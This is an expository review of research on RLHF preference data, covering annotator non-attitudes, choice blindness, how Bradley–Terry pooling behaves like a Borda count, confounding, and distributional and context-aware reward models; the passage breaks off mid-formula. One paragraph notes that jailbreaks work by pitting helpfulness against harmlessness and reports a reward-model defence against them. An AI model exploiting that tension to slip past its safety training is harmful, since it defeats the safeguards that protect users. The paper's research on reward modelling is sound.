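An annotator who has to choose between two goldfish poems will pick one even if she has no opinion about them, and the recorded choice won't show whether she had one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have a preference before worrying about how to model it. They identify three assumptions behind RLHF: each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and combining many responses recovers the true signal when people disagree. Many researchers already dispute the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two.

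Social scientists treat this as a measurement problem. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) traces RLHF back to the theory of revealed preference. In its strict form, that theory treats a preference as nothing more than a choice, so an annotator's answer cannot fail to express one. But developers use annotators' choices to predict what people would favour on prompts that no annotator has seen, and an answer made up to finish the task is a poor guide even to the annotator's next answer.

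### No opinion, a new opinion, or a different question

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer given by someone who has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in 1964, using surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions up to three times between 1956 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one year poorly predicted their answer in another. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers two years apart matched about as poorly as answers four years apart. If opinions had been drifting slowly, the answers would have matched worse over the longer gap. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views on the question and that the rest answered more or less at random.

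According to later work summarised by Ghafouri and colleagues, people answer questions on which they have no opinion because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, but a forced choice between two answers offers no such option. Christopher Achen disputed Converse's conclusion in 1975, arguing that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from a lack of opinions. If so, the remedy is to ask clearer questions.

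People can also form a preference while they are answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build a ranking of options when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than already having a complete one. In an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose between pairs of gambles, such as a near-certain win of $4 and a one-in-three chance of $16. They often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. A single fixed value for each gamble cannot produce both answers. A reward model fitted to the choices would rank the gambles in the opposite order from one fitted to the prices, yet each could accurately predict new answers of the kind it was fitted to.

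*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, those odds would give two identical products a score gap of nearly 1.39.

Some preferences that people construct are still useful as data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility interpretation for many of them. If an annotator picks poem A in 75% of contexts because she sometimes attends to the rhymes and sometimes to the jokes, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Training on her answers becomes a problem when they depend on something the model should not learn, such as which poem was on the right.

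Annotators may also hold firm preferences but interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on, yet each could answer consistently when asked again. Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they understood the question as intended either, since, as Harvey and colleagues point out, they can all misread the concept in the same way. Finding these problems requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators about what they took the question to mean or testing whether an item works differently for different groups.

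Detailed instructions make raters' answers less ambiguous, but the answers then measure how raters apply the developer's standard, which may not be what the raters themselves prefer. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, observe that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour. They also find that RLHF falls short of established standards in survey research, including those for construct validity (whether the questions measure the intended concept) and for defining the population.

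### What repeated questions can reveal

Suppose again that 75% of annotators' picks go to poem A. The Bradley–Terry rule gives a gap of 1.10 regardless of why the picks split that way. Asking the same people again, after they have forgotten their first answers, can distinguish between explanations for the split that a single round of choices cannot.

| What lies behind the 75% | How often a person gives the same answer twice |
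|---|---|
| Every annotator leans towards A and picks it three times in four | 62.5% |
| Half always pick A, and half have no view and pick at random | 75% |
| Three quarters always pick A, and one quarter always pick B | 100% |

In this example, annotators who pick at random shrink A's lead, but A still wins, as everyone with a preference thinks it should. Annotators with no preference distort the result more if something irrelevant sways them. Suppose 40% of annotators have a preference between two answers, and 70% of those prefer the shorter one. The other 60% have no preference, and 70% of them pick the longer answer because it looks thorough. The longer answer then gets 54% of the picks, even though most annotators with a preference favor the shorter one.

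Repeating a question might not reveal which annotators have no view, because their answers would still be consistent if they always picked the longer response. To detect this, a developer would have to vary the length of the responses while keeping their content the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether an annotator's preferences are stable. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, present the two answers in the opposite order, or compare the annotator's answers to different items about the same value. The researchers take instability over time as a sign that annotators have no real opinion (a "non-attitude"), and sensitivity to wording as a sign that they construct their preferences on the spot. None of the checks detects annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" in their own way.

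The cheapest check repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the paper's example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. These repeats can distinguish random answers from strong preferences, but not from weak ones. Out of 20 repeated pairs, someone who guesses will match their earlier answers about 10 times. Someone who picks their favourite 75% of the time will match about 12 or 13 times, and chance alone moves either count by two or more. Someone who picks their favourite 95% of the time will match about 18 times.

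The framework is also stricter than random utility. In its formal version, a person with a real preference should give the same answer almost every time, and any reversal on a binary choice counts as an inconsistency. Excluding annotators who reverse themselves over two nearly equal poems would remove evidence that the poems are close.

### Inconsistent scores in two data sets

Most RLHF data sets contain no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two in which the same person had rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a small language model to find similar prompts rated by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. By that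 measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, the annotator gave different scores to different answers, which is not a contradiction. The underlying rate is also unclear, because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and finds 55% of them inconsistent instead of 20%.

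The seven PluriHarms prompt pairs have a similar problem. The researchers themselves judged that in four of the pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, both prompts ask for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, the first in mild terms and the second with injuries and the cat's decline. A careful reader should score the second prompt higher. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

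A stricter and more informative count in the same paper includes only differences of more than 30 points between prompts that make the same request, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction when one request is worse than the other. That leaves 78 of 673 cases, or 12%. In one of them, an annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and the authors say independent validation would strengthen the result.

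To examine the causes, the team took the 44 PRISM cases in which one person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example, with one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
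| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show what share of all annotations come from people without opinions. Estimating that share would require knowing how many identical items received stable scores.

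The categories also rest on the researchers' reading of the content, because nobody asked the annotators what they were thinking. If the researchers could not imagine a reasonable preference about an exchange, such as a greeting, they tended to classify the instability as a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases with generic content in that category. The researchers present this as evidence that the categories capture something real, but they had used content to help assign the categories, so some of the association results from their method. The greeting scores might instead reflect carelessness or a slip with the slider. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude, so PRISM offers little support for the paper's larger claim that the problem is common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment.

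### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency here involves no repeated items. The researchers first grouped the prompts into harm themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$ they then calculated

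$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]},$$

where the numerator is the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme and the denominator is the average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

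This ratio penalises annotators for distinguishing between degrees of harm. An annotator who gives the mild cat prompt 40 and the graphic one 95 has a higher variance within the theme than one who gives both 95, even though the analysis of prompt pairs treats the first annotator's judgement as correct. A high ratio can therefore come from careful judgement as well as from random answers.

Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and mean harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But the permissive annotators may really think that fewer prompts are harmful, and be more sensitive to the details of each, in which case filtering them out would remove a real opinion from the data.

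The appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts or compare the result with dropping half the annotators at random. The simulations show that the choice of annotators can change a safety label, but not which labels are better.

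Filtering annotators may also be the wrong remedy, given the paper's own results. In a statistical model of the inconsistency ratio, the variance between harm themes was 0.036, the variance between annotators was only 0.008, and the residual variance was 0.026. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained almost nothing. Inconsistency therefore seems to depend more on the subject of the question than on who answers it. The paper leaves open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model.

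### Swapping the answer after the choice

Wu tested whether annotators notice when somebody misreports their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a change "choice blindness". Earlier researchers had shown people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

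Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to choose between the answers in 20 pairs from Bai and colleagues' published data set of chatbot answers. Each pair disappeared after the participant chose. On some trials, the next page showed a single answer, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked them to justify it. On four of these trials per person, 200 in total, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

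Their written reasons show that participants remembered more than that figure suggests. In 69 cases, the reasons matched the answer the participant had chosen, although the participant did not object to the one on the screen. In 71 cases, the reasons were too vague to match either answer. Participants gave reasons that came from the rejected answer in only 42 cases, or 21%. One person had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but then praised a muddled alternative, in which Lucifer was itself a planet, as specific and accurate. Language models did the initial coding of the reasons, with manual checks.

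The swap came after the choice, which limits what the experiment can show about RLHF. Participants' original choices had already been recorded, and nobody replaces them in an ordinary annotation task. Participants didn't choose between the same two answers a second time, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have changed their minds. Someone can have a good reason for preferring one unfamiliar paragraph to another and forget a moment later which one it was. Participants agreed with the data set's original labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close and easy to confuse. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting. Nine who objected to none of their four swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

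Wu replies that it makes no difference to a developer whether annotators noticed the swap without saying so, because the platform records only labels and the training signal is corrupted either way. But the labels in this experiment were correct until Wu swapped them. (A separate experiment, in which Wu deliberately corrupted labels, tested how reward models respond.) The finding has a narrower use for developers who might ask annotators for written reasons as a check on quality, since a fluent reason is weak evidence that the person chose the answer it describes.

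The older studies Wu cites give stronger evidence that choices are unstable, because the swap affected what people did next. Participants who were given the face they had not chosen went on to prefer it in later choices, and people whose answers to a political survey were reversed shifted how they intended to vote. A comparable test for RLHF would show annotators the same pair again after the swap and record whether they picked their original choice or the one falsely attributed to them.

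### Whether statistics can repair the data

Some critics would leave the annotation process alone and improve the noise model. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a good example of what such a model can do. They write the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error from the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers passing influences such as tiredness and distraction. A second version of the model allows the true label to differ from person to person. The team applied the framework to a data set in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for every source of variation the framework includes.

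Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no single noise model can replace their categories, because each category calls for a different response. A developer should drop an answer that contains no information, but might keep one that depends on the wording and fix the wording instead. They also argue that standard noise models are poor at handling errors biased in one direction. This second argument is weaker, because a term like $\rho_i$ is meant to capture that kind of bias in an annotator.

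A more serious limit of the equation is that the true label $\mu_j$ and the item's error $\beta_j$ appear only as a sum, so labels alone cannot separate them. If everyone makes the same mistake about an item, the data look as though the true label were different. An expert can sometimes say what the right label for a sentence was, but no one has that authority over a poem, so the developer cannot tell a taste from a bias when both produce identical choices, as in the length example. Separating the annotator's stable tendency from passing influences is easier, but it requires the same person to label the same item more than once. A richer noise model therefore needs much the same repeated data as the diagnostics it was meant to replace.

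Averaging over many labels removes errors that cancel across annotators, but not errors that shift the whole group, as two prompt pairs from PluriHarms illustrate. The prompts in one pair asked, in different words, how a security researcher would take an app apart to find its weaknesses. About 22% of annotators scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences cancelled. For the reactor pair, 24% of annotators had differences that large, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two reactor prompts really are equivalent, the wording moved the group average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove that difference.

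Randomisation can turn some systematic errors into random ones. If a developer shows each poem on the left half the time, annotators' tendency to pick the one on the right no longer favours either poem. This only works for features that the developer can vary independently of the answer. Length and confidence of tone are part of the answer, so annotators will respond to them wherever the answer appears on the screen.

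Inattention is a simpler explanation than the absence of an attitude for much of the instability, and it fits the greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100 at least as well. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items, and that they vary with wording and content, so inattention probably does not explain all of the instability. It is almost impossible to tell which explanation applies to a single unstable score, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what annotators were thinking. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since careless annotators need better pay, more time or replacement, while attentive annotators without an opinion need an option to say so.

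The most persuasive reply is that RLHF usually asks which of two concrete answers is better, while Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from scores. Christiano and colleagues had already found scores less consistent than comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. An annotator who feels generous on Monday and strict on Tuesday might score two answers 80 and 60 the first day and 60 and 40 the second. Both scores drop by 20 points, enough to count as inconsistent in PRISM, but she prefers the same answer on both days. The rates of inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms therefore can't be applied to pairwise choice data.

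But the share of comparisons that are clear-cut may be shrinking, since programs now check many of the answers that are plainly right or wrong. As models improve, both candidates are also more likely to be fluent and broadly correct. Annotators are most likely to be unsure what they prefer in the comparisons that remain.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that training a policy on annotators' picks could give it the wrong goal even if every pick expressed a stable preference that the annotator would stand by. They call the approach they oppose "preferentist". As *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarizes their account, this approach assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching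 AI models to preference data is a sound way to make the models safe.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to each part. Preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call something kind or fair, and using a single score assumes, perhaps wrongly, that any two values can be traded against each other. They also argue that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory, the standard account on which one should choose the option with the highest average value. The theory also does not separate acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so a person who consistently wants flattery satisfies it as well as one who consistently wants the truth.

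*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference ordering records that someone ranks A above B but not why, so it offers no basis for deciding whether the ranking should apply in a new situation. Economists have tried to repair preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or by correcting for known biases, but each repair depends on a judgement about what is good for people that the preferences don't supply. This argument is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point that separating wants from mistakes takes normative assumptions, but it applies even to wants that involve no mistake.

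Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of preferences. Everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards, they argue. An assistant would then avoid flattery because good assistants are honest, even if users reliably picked the flattering answer.

The proposal would change the question annotators answer, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular reply meets the standard for honesty or tact. Developers already give annotators instructions of roughly this kind. Annotators can interpret "honest" in different ways, as they do "helpful". They can also have no opinion about whether a reply was tactful until they are asked, and then form one from whatever the wording brings to mind.

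## Disagreement between people and confounding in preference data

Annotators can disagree even when each holds a stable preference and reports it without error. A reward model trained on their pooled choices still has to give each answer a single score. The highest-scoring answer can then depend on decisions that look purely technical, such as which pairs of answers the developer shows the annotators.

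### What one score makes of two rankings

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three poems in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Poem A would win a majority vote against either B or C by 60% to 40%. Everyone prefers B to C.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking again follows total wins. B's win rates add up to 1.4 (0.4 against A and 1 against C), A's to 1.2 and C's to 0.4, so B ranks first. With A's score set to zero, the fitted scores are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do, and more data of the same kind would not correct this error.

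The winner depends on which pairs annotators compare and how often. If they compare only A and B, A leads by $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. If they compare all three pairs equally often, B leads because it wins every comparison with C, a poem that nobody ranks first. A comes first if they see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. In RLHF the policy writes the answers, so the mix of pairs depends on what the policy tends to produce.

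Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be who the annotator is, which instructions she had, the day of the week, or even the random noise in her judgement. If developers draw pairs uniformly at random and collect unlimited data, the fitted scores rank the options by

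$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$ when all the contexts are mixed together. This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it. With two points for first place and one for second, the average annotator gives A 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4, which match the win totals.

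*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every rival head to head, as happens with A. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution about comparing RLHF to voting, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect data. The theorem also lets each option's score vary freely, whereas a neural network computes all its scores with shared parameters. The theorem therefore describes what pooling tends towards, and a particular network may behave differently.

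Whether passing over A is a mistake depends on how strongly people prefer some poems to others. Suppose the 60% and the 40% each value their first, second and third choices at 10, 9 and 0. B's average value is then 9.4 and A's is 6, so B should win. But if the 60% value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0, A's average is still 6 and B's is only 1.4. People make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value, but people would have to give ratings consistently and on a common scale.

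Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of value from this change and 20% lose 10 units because they never learn how to pay for college. Users lose 1.2 units on average, even though four in five choices favour the change.

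Annotators who understand the rule also have a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, the win totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would come first. A would also win if just over a third of them lied this way. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting. Crowdworkers seldom know this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

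Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which estimate the possible scores for each answer and how likely each score is. In the poem example, such a model could give B a score of 1, C a score of 0, and A a score of 2 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. Independent draws from these distributions reproduce all three choice rates exactly, which no three single scores can do. A's wide spread shows that people disagree about it. But the scores are partly arbitrary. Replacing A's 2 with a 10 would fit the choices equally well, so the average score still doesn't settle whether A or B is better.

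The team tested the method on Bai and colleagues' mixture of helpfulness and harm comparisons. The comparisons were not labelled by goal, but the distributional model identified this hidden context and gave a wide spread of scores where the two goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Penalising answers with a wide spread of scores sharply reduced how often the reward model preferred the jailbroken answer.

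### How much annotators disagree, and whose side the model takes

All this would matter little if most disagreement came from careless mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. After setting aside cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

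The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in one data set and 44% in the other. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. About a fifth of the disagreements came from vague prompts, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", to which one answer described the software and the other acted as the server. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% and 24% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. But they inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with one another, and a visible difference in length doesn't prove that an annotator had a settled view about length.

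Standard reward models scored pairs that divided annotators much like pairs they agreed on. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. These gaps suggest that the model had learned little about which pairs divide people, though some gap is right when three out of four annotators favour the same answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label instead of the majority label, and it too failed to separate divided pairs from agreed ones.

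Even a correct gap of zero does not distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from one that splits the annotators into two opposed halves. Zhang and colleagues' own distributional models were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks above a randomly chosen agreed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

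A pooled model may match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested this by putting survey questions to seven open reward models, mostly during 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups in American opinion polls. The choice of model affected the overall match more than the choice of group did. On a second data set, PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect.

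However, the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were worse at matching some religious groups and people at the political extremes. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for citizenship groups (0.05).

Reward models may match some groups better than others without having learned any group's views. A model that can't distinguish better survey answers from worse ones will give them all similar scores. The resulting percentages will be nearly even, so they will be closest to those of whichever group is most evenly split. Several such models would therefore rank the groups in much the same order. The poor match with people at the extremes is as consistent with this explanation as with real bias.

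Elle also tested instructions about whose opinion the models should reflect, for instance by adding that the respondent was born female. These instructions had very small effects and did not reliably improve the match with the named group. On a test of stereotypes, similar instructions made two of the models more likely to favour the stereotyped sentence and another less likely.

### Answers as treatments

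So far, every annotator has been equally likely to see every pair. In practice, users often choose between two answers to a prompt they wrote themselves, so people with different tastes judge different material. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this with the tools that medical researchers use when patients choose their own treatments. The prompt $x$ and the two answers $y$ and $y'$ are the treatment, and the user's choice is the outcome. Each person has a potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$ for every pair they might have seen. It is 1 if they would pick $y$ and 0 if they would pick $y'$. The data contain this outcome only for the pairs they did see.

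A developer wants to know the average of $L(x;y,y')$ over the whole population but observes only the average among people who saw that pair. The two are equal,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x;y,y')\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y'\big],$$

under three assumptions:

1. Consistency: the recorded pick is the one the person would make when shown that pair.
2. Unconfoundedness: which pairs people see is unrelated to what they would pick.
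3. Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The third assumption fails for language because almost every possible answer is missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. A limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and tone, must capture everything about the text that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. A reward model can then learn from choices between answers in the data and predict choices between new answers with the same features.

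In their example of confounding, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts write 80% of the specialised questions and pick the technical answer 90% of the time, while other people pick it 20% of the time. The data then show a 76% preference for technical answers to specialised questions. If experts are 10% of the population and everyone judged the same questions, the figure would be 27%. The 76% is correct for the people who currently ask such questions, but it misleads the developer when the users change or when a patient asks a question that usually comes from a doctor.

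Spurious features can mislead a reward model even when all annotators have the same taste. If complete answers are nearly always long, the data contain few short, complete answers, and the model can learn to reward length instead of completeness. Here it is unclear whether length affects people's choices at all, whereas in the earlier example of half a point for length, the effect was known and it was unclear whether it reflected a taste or a mistake.

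Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when two qualities of an answer are correlated in the training data. They used scores from UltraFeedback, a data set that rates answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, generated choices from it, and trained Bradley–Terry models without showing them either score. Raising the correlation between the two qualities from 0 to 0.9 in the 15,000 training pairs lowered accuracy on new choices of the same kind only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

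Those conflicting pairs are the ones that show how much each quality matters. If the differences in the two qualities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, conflicting pairs make up a share $\tfrac12-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of the data, which is half with no correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback itself is 0.63. Conflicting pairs are harder even for the model trained without any correlation, which accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. This is probably because the two qualities partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward.

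A second experiment examined confounding by people's aims. In Bai and colleagues' data, annotators judging helpfulness saw ordinary requests, and those judging harm saw provocative ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues had created an extended version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which of two replies to an ordinary request is less harmful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used it to vary how often the annotator's aim matched the type of prompt. They gave each reward model the aim but not the type of prompt. The simple model took the aim as an additional input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each aim, and its training penalised it for retaining information that revealed the aim.

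| Training pairs in which aim and prompt type match | Simple model, matched test pairs | Simple model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, matched test pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random assignment) | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% (as in the original data) | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

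The better design helped only when the training data contained some mismatched pairs. For the adversarial model, random assignment raised accuracy on mismatched pairs by about 10 points and lowered it on matched pairs by about 2. A developer who tested only on data like the original would therefore choose the confounded model. The experiment has an artificial advantage, because real users don't announce their aims, and a synthetic procedure, rather than people, labeled the mismatched pairs.

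Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and answers across a representative population as the gold standard. They also recommend recording information about annotators, asking them for their reasons, and choosing the comparisons that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. Wu's experiment with swapped answers is a reason for caution about asking for reasons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's most specific proposal is to build counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt that differ in only one feature. If two goldfish poems have the same content but one is longer, any tendency to choose one over the other is an effect of length.

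Counterfactual pairs that differ only in length are difficult to write, because a longer poem usually also contains an extra joke or a weaker line. They also can't show whether people are right to respond to length. Some researchers assume an answer. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, Liu and colleagues treat every feature unrelated to the prompt, including length, as spurious and augment the training data to cancel its effect.

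Random assignment removes the confounding that arises when people write their own prompts, but it may bring in more choices from people with no opinion. A user who wrote a question knows what she needed, so her choice is better informed than the choice of a stranger assigned it at random, who may have no view about which answer is better. Annotators could judge answers to both their own prompts and randomly assigned ones, which would let a developer compare how the same person judges each kind.

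### What the proposed remedies achieve

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put the missing context into the reward model's input. They object that a distributional model leaves the context implicit, so it can show that people disagree about poem A without showing who likes it. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate of it, and $\hat c$ the context that the developer guesses. Then

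$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| .$$

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the context, and the second is the additional error from inferring the wrong context.

The first term was measured on over 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which the better answer depends entirely on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and one about sales for a business competition. Without the context, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer 51% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 87% when it was given a short statement of what mattered, and to 98.5% after further training on such examples.

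Real choices were harder to predict because GPT-4 had to guess the context. On 1,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, adding a context guessed from the prompt and the answers raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had picked, but the context could then reveal that choice. A person's earlier choices may be a fairer basis for inferring context. With five invented user profiles, accuracy averaged 53% without a profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 simulated these users, so their choices were probably more uniform than a real person's.

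These results are compatible with Elle's failure to steer reward models by naming a demographic group. Knowing that an essay is for a nutrition class helps a reader judge what a good answer should contain, but knowing someone's sex helps very little. Pitis and colleagues also found that reward models sometimes ignored clear instructions. When they asked their trained model for the worse answer, it still agreed with the original Chatbot Arena choices 52% of the time, whereas a model that followed the instruction would rarely have agreed.

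Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score and change the training loss. They asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times and computed a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten verdicts agree and 0 if they split evenly. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big),$$

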